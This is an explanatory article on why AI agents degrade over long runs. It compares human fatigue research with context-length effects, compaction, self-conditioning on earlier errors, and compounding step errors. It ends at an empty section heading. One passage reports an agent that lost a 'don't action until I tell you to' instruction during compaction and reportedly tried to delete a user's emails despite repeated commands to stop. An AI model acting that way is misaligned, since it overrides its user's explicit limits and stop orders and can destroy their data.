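# Fatigue-like degradation in long-running AI agents

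## What is fatigue, and what changes inside an agent as it works?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and acts again. Agents now work for hours at a stretch on programming, research and office tasks, and their work often gets worse as a run goes on. They repeat mistakes, lose track of the goal, or stop following instructions they followed earlier. People who work too long without a break do similar things, and some researchers use the words "fatigue" and "aging" for the decline in agents. Whether those words fit depends on what fatigue is in people and what changes in an agent during a long run.

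Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to rebuild part of a website, and the project's instruction file includes a rule that every new function must start with a comment explaining what it does. The agent writes these comments in the first hour, but in the fifth it writes function after function without them, even though the rule is still in the file and the model hasn't changed.

Measurements show something like this, though less neatly. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tracked whether agents kept following a target instruction as they wrote one function after another in a single continuous run. The odds of compliance were about 5.6% lower, on average, with each additional function. A steady decline at that rate would leave the odds after twenty functions at roughly a third of their starting value, but compliance instead fell and then partly recovered,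 mostly because the agents had moved on to a different kind of file. About two-thirds of the non-baseline runs contained at least one omission. In those runs, the first omission tended to come early, at the fourth function in the median case, and the agents still complied 55% of the time after it.

Agents may also break written rules for reasons unrelated to fatigue. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against changes that three widely used coding agents had made to public software projects, and found mean compliance of 59.8%. The instructions split sharply between those the agents always followed and those they never followed. So an agent that breaks a rule in its fifth hour may have been just as likely to break it in its first. Showing a decline requires measuring compliance both early and late in the run.

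### Fatigue in people

Researchers who study human fatigue separate the decline that comes from staying on one task from the decline that comes from staying awake.

The classic work on time on task began in 1943, when Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of the job, a clock hand moved in regular steps and the observer had to report an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes this curve as typical of the "vigilance decrement", the gradual loss of the ability to keep watch for rare but important signals. Researchers still disagree about its cause. Some think that much of the decrement comes from a change in the observer's threshold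 for reporting. On this view, people perceive the double jump about as well as before but need to be more certain before they report it, so a lower score does not always mean worse perception.

For sleep, the standard framework is the two-process model, which the Swiss sleep researcher Alexander Borbély introduced in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, which builds up while a person is awake and drains away during sleep. Borbély (2022), in *The two-process model of sleep regulation*, recalls that sleep deprivation experiments pointed to an exponential decline: in the sleeping brain, the slow waves that track sleep pressure fade quickly at first and then more slowly. The other process is the body clock, which runs on a cycle of about 24 hours and pushes for wakefulness most strongly in the early evening. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*,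 give a simple approximation for how the two combine:

impairment ≈ sleep pressure − the clock's pressure for wakefulness

This explains why someone who has stayed up all night can do better the next afternoon than at four in the morning, despite having been awake longer. The model is a good first account but incomplete. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews 40 years of experiments and finds some results that support the model and others that conflict with it.

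Researchers usually measure these effects with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person spends ten minutes responding as fast as possible to a signal that appears at random intervals. A reaction that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse. People do not get noticeably better with practice, so a change in the score reflects the person's condition rather than learning. Lapses become more frequent as a sitting goes on, and Van Dongen and Dinges note that a 20-minute sitting produces far more than twice as many as a 10-minute one.

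In one experiment, 13 young men stayed awake for 88 hours. Their lapses increased each day and were worse at night than in the daytime before and after. After two nights with seven hours in bed, their performance had almost returned to its starting level.

More worryingly, milder sleep loss can cause impairment that builds up over days. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes an experiment in which healthy adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. After three baseline days with eight hours in bed, the researchers allowed 13 of them four hours a night, 13 of them six hours and 9 of them eight hours, for 14 nights. Everyone did the vigilance task every two hours while awake. In the four-hour and six-hour groups, lapses rose day after day. On day seven, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses over nine sittings and the four-hour group averaged 70, according to *Behavioral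 and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007), a review from the same laboratory. By the end, both groups were as impaired as people who had gone one to three nights without sleep.

People's ratings of their own sleepiness barely changed while their lapses kept increasing. At the end of the two weeks, when performance was at its worst, those sleeping four or six hours a night reported feeling "only slightly sleepy". This is a problem for any rule on working hours that relies on people to notice when they need to stop. The lapses are also hard to explain with the two-process model. In that model, high sleep pressure drains faster, so a person on short nights should settle into a new balance within a few days, but performance kept getting worse.

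Recovery from the two weeks of restricted sleep was slower than recovery from the 88 hours awake, and two nights with eight hours in bed removed only part of the deficit. On a different test, of mental addition and subtraction, even the four-hour group's scores stayed almost flat over the two weeks. The eight-hour group improved steadily with practice over the same days, and without that comparison the researchers could have concluded that four hours of sleep did no harm to arithmetic.

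### What carries over inside an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets and which ordinary use does not alter. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next token, and the context window is the most that the context can hold. Given a context of *n* tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

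P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token *n*; weights)

The software around the model then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats. The expression has no term for how long the model has been running or how much it has done. If the weights are the same in the first hour and the fifth, any difference in the probabilities must come from the tokens in the context.

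The harness turns this function into an agent. It is the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and controls what stays in the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, the permissions that apply, any project instructions, the current folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Each such action is a step and makes the prompt longer. An agent can take hundreds of steps before it returns an answer.

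The requests are also stateless, so the model has access to the earlier conversation only because the harness sends it again each time. Five hours into a task, each request therefore starts a fresh calculation on a long record of what happened, rather than continuing a single five-hour process of thinking.

Servers keep one thing between requests, a cache of intermediate values, but wear does not build up in it. Processing a long prompt produces many of these values, and providers store them so that they do not have to compute them again at every step. The cache only works when the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one. If the harness changes the list of tools halfway through a session, the server has to recompute the values from the text, which is slower and more expensive. Recomputing them does not restore the model, because the new values come from the same weights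 and the same kind of calculation as the cached ones.

If you copied the full context from the fifth hour to a server that had been idle all day, the model there, with the same weights, would assign the same probabilities to the next token, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If you gave the original server a short context and a new task, the model would start in the same state as it did that morning. Waiting itself has no effect, so an agent that waits five hours for a program to compile ends up with its old context plus the compiler's output.

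When the context approaches the limit of the window, the harness can replace the earlier part with something shorter so that the same session can continue. This is called compaction. In the early version that Bolin describes, the model wrote a summary and the harness used it in place of the conversation. The newer version returns a list that includes an encrypted item, which the user cannot read but the harness still stores and sends as input.

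Compaction can remove an instruction altogether. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and, by her account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the instruction was lost in the process. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. The missing comments in the website example could have the same cause, or the rule could still be in the context but have less influence than it had at the start. The two failures look alike from the outside but have different remedies.

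Many agents have stored memory, meaning notes, summaries or instruction files that the harness loads when a new session begins. An error in such a file comes back every session. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Assunção (2026) gave agents three out-of-date instructions from real projects and analysed 732 runs by two models. With one of these, an obsolete command for running tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly a third more tool calls than with the correct command, or about two more per run. The agents generally recovered from the immediate failure, but none fixed the file, so the problem would have recurred in the next session.

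The agent's changes to its environment persist too. By the fifth hour, a coding agent is working on software it has already changed, and everything it has done since the second hour may depend on a poor decision it made then. A newly started agent would find that software just as hard to work with.

So if an agent does get "tired", the tiredness must be in its context, in stored files, or in the state of the world it is working on. A person's tiredness is in the body, where nobody can read, copy or delete it.

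### Telling fatigue from other kinds of decline

A state-dependent impairment is a drop in performance caused by a system's current condition while its underlying ability is unchanged. A sleepy driver has such an impairment, but a driver who never learned to park does not, nor does one who struggles because the road is icy. Performance when rested can be a poor predictor of performance when impaired. In work that Van Dongen and Dinges describe, people's rested performance explained less than a quarter of the variation in their performance after a night without sleep.

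Fatigue is only one kind of state-dependent impairment, so a decline late in a run could be another kind. Human fatigue suggests five tests for whether such a decline is fatigue.

1. The same task goes worse later. The difficulty has to be equal, since the last part of a job is often the hardest, and the comparison needs a rested control. The arithmetic scores of the short sleepers show how practice can hide an impairment.

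2. The cause is the amount of work done, whatever its content. Five hours of clean work should do about as much damage as five hours full of mistakes. This is the test that separates fatigue from drunkenness, which also makes people worse at the same task, affects many abilities at once, wears off, and distorts their judgement of themselves. Sleep pressure meets it fairly well, because it builds up with hours awake. The vigilance decrement meets it less well: *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reviews evidence that its speed and size depend on the demands of the task.

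3. The decline spreads to unrelated tasks. Short sleep affected working memory as well as reaction time. The spread can be uneven, and the people whose reactions suffer most are not always the ones whose memory does.

4. Rest restores performance. Rest here means a pause from the work, without new instructions, better tools or an easier assignment. Recovery need not be complete at once, as the two weeks of short nights showed.

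5. The sufferer misjudges its own condition. This is the least universal of the five, even in people. Those who miss a whole night of sleep feel it immediately; it was the people on four or six hours a night who were badly impaired and thought they were more or less fine.

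## Does a longer context make a model worse at the same task?

An agent's context grows with every step, so by the fifth hour the model may be choosing its next action based on several hundred thousand tokens of text. Researchers can test the effect of length separately from the effect of hours of work by giving a model a short task, giving it the same task inside a much longer text, and comparing the scores. A lower score on the longer input is called context rot.

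Whether a longer context makes a model worse became a practical question when context windows grew. A larger window lets a model accept more text, but doesn't ensure that the model can use it well. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls that windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million around 2024, and that many developers hoped to put everything in the context and let the model work out what was relevant.

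### The Chroma experiments

The best-known evidence is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less to read. Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote the report, and two of them are Chroma cofounders. But the code is public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

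Most of the experiments build on a common test called "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long document and asks the model a question about it. Models had come close to perfect scores on this test, but the usual version lets them match words in the question to the same words in the needle. To make matching harder, Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions, some phrased much like the question and others only loosely related to it. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1, the needles scored from 0.445 to 0.775 against one question and from 0.521 to 0.829 against the other. The haystacks were essays by the investor Paul Graham and a collection of research papers. Chroma ran each combination at eight input lengths, with the needle in 11 positions.

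In short inputs, the better models found even the loosely related needles. Scores fell as Chroma added text, and they fell faster for the loosely related ones. The needle and the question stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the drop. The needle's position made no notable difference.

Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. One question asked for the best writing advice the writer got from a college classmate, and the right answer was to write every week. One distractor gave advice from a college professor instead, and another gave advice from a high school classmate. A single distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the losses were larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one. A coding agent will probably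 have the same problem, because its context fills up with near-duplicates such as old versions of a file and abandoned plans.

All 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were shuffled than when the essays were left coherent. This is surprising because you might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma has no explanation for it. The result means that two inputs of the same length can reduce performance by different amounts.

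Chroma ran a more realistic experiment with LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's earlier chats. It compared full chat histories, averaging about 113,000 tokens, with versions cut down to the relevant parts, averaging about 300. Across the 306 prompts, every model did clearly better on the short versions. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when given the full histories. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, when it did. This resembles the explanation that the vigilance decrement comes from a stricter threshold for reporting a signal.

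In the last experiment, the model had to copy a text that repeated one word, such as "apple", except for a single odd word, such as "apples". The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words, and every model copied the longer ones less accurately. Some models kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Chroma did not really hold the difficulty fixed here, since copying a longer text gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

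While copying 5,000 repetitions of "golden", the small open model Qwen3-8B began to produce sentences about needing to take a break and perhaps going to the beach. These sentences should not be read as a report of the model's condition. Once the copying fails, a model can continue with almost any kind of text from its training, and people write a lot about needing a break. When Gemini 2.5 Pro broke down on long texts, for example, its output included strings of syllables and what looks like part of a web address about sheriff's deputies in Orange County.

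### Length without distraction

Chroma's results don't show whether models fail to find the relevant text or fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information needed to solve each problem and the question. They put the information at the start because *Lost in the Middle* (2023) had found that models have the most trouble with information in the middle of a long input. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

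Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly when 30,000 tokens of filler were added, about as many as without filler. But its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%, even though the input took up less than a quarter of the model's stated context window.

The filler in that test was ordinary prose, which could have been distracting, so the researchers replaced it with blank spaces. Llama's score on adding three numbers from a list of fifty still fell by 48%. One problem stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asked for x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100 and then, three lines later, that it did not have the value of x2.

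Finally, the researchers masked the filler, which means that the model could not draw on it at all. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. Scores still fell on all four tasks, both for Llama and for Mistral 7B, another small open model:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
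|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Larger commercial models generally lost much less accuracy, although the researchers could only test them with blank spaces, not masking. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on general knowledge, and it still got every sum right. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. The exception was a Claude model, whose general-knowledge score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form. The Claude results may also be unreliable because the paper identifies the model as 3.7 Sonnet in one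 place and 3.5 in another, and gives identical figures for two different tasks.

The effect in these experiments resembles fatigue in one respect. Blank filler contains no mistakes and nothing confusing, so some of the harm comes from the amount of context alone, just as people get worse at tasks the longer they are awake. But the models had not done any work. An agent that opens a 100,000-token log file in its first minute suffers much of the decline that another agent develops over an afternoon.

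### Why length can matter

The usual explanation starts with attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into the calculation of the next one. A model has many attention heads that do this in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it is at that moment, and then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score of *j*) over all tokens *j*

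The weights always add up to 1, so each extra token takes some weight away from the others. Suppose a head has one relevant token, with a score 8 higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens, and the irrelevant tokens all have the same score. The relevant token then gets a weight of

e^8 / (e^8 + *n*)

Since e^8 is about 2,981, the relevant token's weight is about 0.75 with 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 0.23 with 10,000 and 0.03 with 100,000. At 100,000, the relevant token still has by far the highest weight of any single token, but the head outputs a weighted average of all the tokens, and irrelevant tokens get 97% of the weight.

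The same arithmetic shows why distractors are so harmful. A distractor whose score is only 1 below that of the relevant token takes as much weight as 1,097 ordinary irrelevant tokens. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why Chroma's distractors did more damage in longer inputs, because in this simple case the relevant token outscores the distractor by the same amount at any length.

Training can offset the dilution. To keep the weight at 0.75, the relevant token's score advantage has to rise from 8 at 1,000 irrelevant tokens to about 12.6 at 100,000 and 14.9 at a million, a modest increase for a thousandfold longer input. A model can learn to produce larger score differences if its training includes enough long examples where they improve its predictions. Real models also have many layers, so later layers can use information that earlier ones have already picked out. Some designs increase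 the score differences automatically as the input grows.

Dilution can't fully explain the drop, because task scores fell even when the filler was masked and got no weight. The likely cause in that experiment is position encoding, the method a model uses to track the order of tokens. In Llama and Mistral, as in most current models, the attention score for two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. If the model rarely had to connect tokens 30,000 apart during training, its attention scores at that distance may be unreliable.

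Such pairs are scarce in ordinary text. A document of *L* tokens contains *L* − *d* pairs of tokens at distance *d*. A document of 8,000 tokens therefore has 7,999 pairs of neighbours, 1,000 pairs 7,000 tokens apart, and none 30,000 apart. Du and colleagues favour this explanation, which other researchers had already proposed for other failures with long inputs.

The researchers also put the blank spaces first and the information right next to the question. This removes the effect of distance, but attention can spread over the blanks and become diluted. Scores fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Scores therefore dropped both when the researchers removed dilution and when they removed distance, which suggests that each contributes.

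### How much of the effect remains

All of these models are now old, and developers have since worked hard on improving how models handle long inputs. A common test is the eight-needle version of MRCR v2. The model gets a long conversation in which the user makes eight very similar requests, and it has to reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the third. This is much harder than finding a single needle, because the other seven responses act as distractors.

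Many models did badly on it at first. At a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3% on its release in November 2025, according to R&D World. Figures from early 2026 in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M-Token Context* range from 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. All Things How compares Opus 4.6 with its successor at two lengths, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does the same for two of that company's models from 2026. The comparison between lengths matters most here, because it shows how far each model falls below its own score on shorter inputs:

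| Model | Score at the shorter length | Score at the longer length | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | 17.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | 3.7 |

For the Claude models, the two lengths are 256,000 and one million tokens. OpenAI's scores cover the ranges 256,000 to 512,000 and 512,000 to one million, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

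GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, nearly removes the effect on this test. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a continuing problem with long contexts. But Opus 4.7 did far worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at both lengths, even though it was better at programming, scoring 64.3% against 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test.

Scores still drop more on tasks that require more than finding a passage. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of connections between points and has to trace routes through them. According to figures Agentpedia gives from Anthropic's testing, Claude Mythos 5's score on one version fell from 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But Chroma points out that the longer versions also contain more connections to trace, so some of the drop comes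 from the task being harder.

The newest Claude models are harder to judge. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists just one test under long context, a programming benchmark called ProgramBench. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model, which has a million-token context window, first on an index that combines nine tests, but a combined score can't show whether the model does worse near the end of its window.

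The 2025 effect has almost disappeared in at least one leading model when the task is to find a specific passage. The same may not be true of reasoning, because the models Du and colleagues tested could recite everything they needed and still got the answers wrong. The best way to find out would be to repeat their experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, with the same short problems and blank filler of up to a million tokens.

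### When more context helps

People add text to a model's context because it usually helps. A model that has seen a few past invoices with the correct accounting entries will probably do better on the next invoice than one that has seen only the instructions. A coding agent has to open a file before it can fix a bug in it.

The model itself writes some of the useful text in its context. Many models can "think" before they answer by writing out intermediate reasoning, which also takes up space in the context. In Chroma's LongMemEval experiment, models did better with thinking turned on, for both the short and the full chat histories, but they still did worse with the full histories.

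The benefit can be very large for agents. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. The first run cost $26,000 and the second cost $19,000. According to Willison, the second harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning available from one request to the next and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. Because this harness both keeps reasoning and shortens the conversation, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that forgetting earlier reasoning can hurt an agent more than keeping it.

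Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Fable 5 improves its results on long tasks by using its own notes. An agent in its fifth hour may therefore have an advantage over one that has just started, because it has learned how the project works and which fixes have failed. This makes the harm from a longer context easy to miss in ordinary use. If an agent does equally well early and late in a run, what it has learned may be offsetting that harm, as practice made up for lost sleep in the arithmetic test.

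## Do an agent's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely?

In the context-length experiments, researchers added mostly harmless filler. A working agent's context also holds its own earlier output, including its mistakes. If seeing those mistakes leads to more of them, an agent could get steadily worse during a long run. But long tasks fail more often than short ones even when the agent doesn't get worse, so it helps to start with that simpler effect.

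### Failure at a constant error rate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any single mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting through *t* steps is then

P(success) = *p*^*t*

and the chance falls to 50% at

*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

If a single mistake fails the task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. The agent with 99% accuracy completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks, even though it is as likely to get the 200th step right as the first. Similarly, someone who rolls a die 30 times will almost certainly roll a six, even though the chance is the same on every roll.

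So evidence of anything like fatigue would have to be a fall in *p* during the run, not a lower success rate on longer tasks. The formula also assumes that agents never recover from a mistake, which is often false.

### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether *p* stays constant, using a task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals after those two turns are 88 and 57.

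The first test used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to give the total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns fell. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the fall came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

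To find out why accuracy drops over a long conversation, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which suggests that the longer context itself lowers accuracy. When the researchers raised the share of wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

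Larger models were less affected by length but still self-conditioned. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but got worse as the researchers added errors. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the most probable way, which is also why they can pick up a task from a few worked examples in a prompt. A long record of wrong sums acts as a set of examples too, making another wrong sum more probable.

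This differs from fatigue because a hundred correct turns and a hundred wrong turns are the same amount of work but affect the next turn differently. The decline that occurs even when all earlier turns are correct is closer to fatigue, and the largest models showed almost none of it over 100 turns.

Self-conditioning also can't explain an agent's first mistake, because the context contains no mistakes until then. But it can turn one mistake into many. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate per step until its first mistake and 5% afterwards. Over 200 steps it will make about 6.5 mistakes on average, compared with 2 if the rate had stayed at 1%. Its chance of a flawless run is 13% in both cases. Self-conditioning therefore matters most in work where a few mistakes are tolerable or fixable but many are not.

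Reasoning models, which think before they answer, did much better. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. The setup also deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so the models may have approached each turn more independently.

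Simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models were still more likely to make mistakes after earlier ones when their history included step-by-step reasoning. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context window and introduced new mistakes.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six. These figures are from 2025 and are now of historical interest, and they describe one long reply rather than a long session.

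Self-conditioning is harder to see in realistic agent tasks, where there is often no agreed right answer at each step. Sinha and colleagues searched another group's annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier errors. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. They based these estimates on written descriptions, without the rewritten histories that made the running-sum result convincing.

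### New mistakes and old ones carried forward

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found a decline within runs across more models and tasks. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four synthetic tasks: keeping account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string of characters, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. In the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after their first error.

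Some of that fall may come from earlier mistakes. In the string task, one wrong edit makes every later version of the string wrong, even if the agent does all the remaining edits correctly. The scoring in the running-sum experiment separated this effect from a growing tendency to make new mistakes, but Mittal's figures don't.

Mittal also tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context, by presenting three of the tasks in three ways:

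| Condition | What the model received | Fall in the odds of success when the number of steps doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | About 36% |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with a shortened history | About 50% |
| Padded | All the instructions in one message | About 33% |

The padded condition started from a lower success rate, but its decline was statistically indistinguishable from the natural condition's. Since shortening the context made the decline steeper, Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes it, not context length. Ruling out context length is too strong, because a shortened history may leave out something the model needs, and the harm from losing it could easily outweigh any benefit from a shorter context.

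Success rates fell most steeply on the chain of links. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, and no model succeeded in more than a third of runs with sixteen. (Mittal writes that eight models were at or near the ceiling with two links, but the results table shows seven.) The models were small or old, and included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, so these success rates are weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026.

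In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored different parts of a 400-step task separately. The small model Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed one record at a time. If the record's code had appeared before, the model had to flag the record as a duplicate. Otherwise, it had to number the record, copy its code and add two numbers. Serval ran the main test 20 times, then repeated those runs on a second machine.

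The counter was right at all 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed roughly level, although the data don't rule out a modest rise. The error rate in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

But duplicates had also become harder to recognise by the second half, because there were more codes to confuse with each other and some duplicates repeated a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier. When the repeat came only 5 or 40 steps after the original, the model missed no more of them late in the run than early. The rise in errors therefore doesn't clearly show the model getting worse at the same task. The rise also doesn't seem to require self-conditioning, because it still appeared when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, but this result rests on only five late errors on each machine.

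Partway through a run, Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. In a sense it made no new mistake, because each count was one more than the last. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. A model can therefore reach a wrong result even while doing each step properly, and it may need a reliable outside record to detect the error. Serval supplied that record here, but a deployed agent would need another source, such as a program that keeps the count.

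### Are reasoning models immune?

Experiments after the Qwen3 result show that how well thinking keeps earlier mistakes from leading to more depends on the model and on what the earlier mistakes look like. The Qwen3 result had suggested that thinking solves the problem.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a problem together with one or two failed attempts at it, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. The attempts came from a few of the open models in the study, so most models were reading another model's mistakes. The scores below are for 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 answers per problem:

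| Model | No earlier attempt | One failed attempt | Two failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two strongest models lost a few points, though with only 13 problems some of that could be chance. On another competition, GPT-5 scored about one point higher with a failed attempt than without one. The open models mostly lost far more, including Qwen3-32B, whose family had ignored its wrong answers in the running-sum experiment. The difference may be that those answers were bare numbers, which are easy to ignore, while a failed attempt at the same problem contains a whole line of argument.

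The models seem to reuse part of that argument even after they reject it. Cheng and colleagues tested this with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Solutions written after a failed attempt were closer in structure to that attempt than solutions written from scratch were. On most tasks, scores still dropped when the models were told that the attempt was wrong. Some models recovered when they worked out for themselves that it was wrong, but gpt-oss-20b still did badly.

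*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that showing small programming models their own failed program lowered their scores by 6.1 percentage points. A similar amount of correct code from other tasks did not, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the harm. The effect was absent in the largest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters.

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models became more confident after seeing earlier answers to a question in their context, even when those answers were wrong. The more wrong answers they saw, the more likely they were to follow them. An agent's confidence late in a run may therefore be a poor guide to whether it has made a mistake.

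Deleting a model's old reasoning may keep it from being misled, but the model sometimes needs that reasoning. Pai and Xian (2026) found one such case in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one wrong digit would ruin the result. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer got it exactly right. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some because the researchers aborted them during development.

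A success rate of 21 in 34 over 196 steps corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 99.75% per step. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, success collapsed. Putting the same words in the visible part of its replies did not help, so the model may rely on having its reasoning in the format used in training. Even a fairly small model can perform well over many steps, but its performance can depend on details of the harness that are unrelated to how long the agent has worked.

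### How often agents recover

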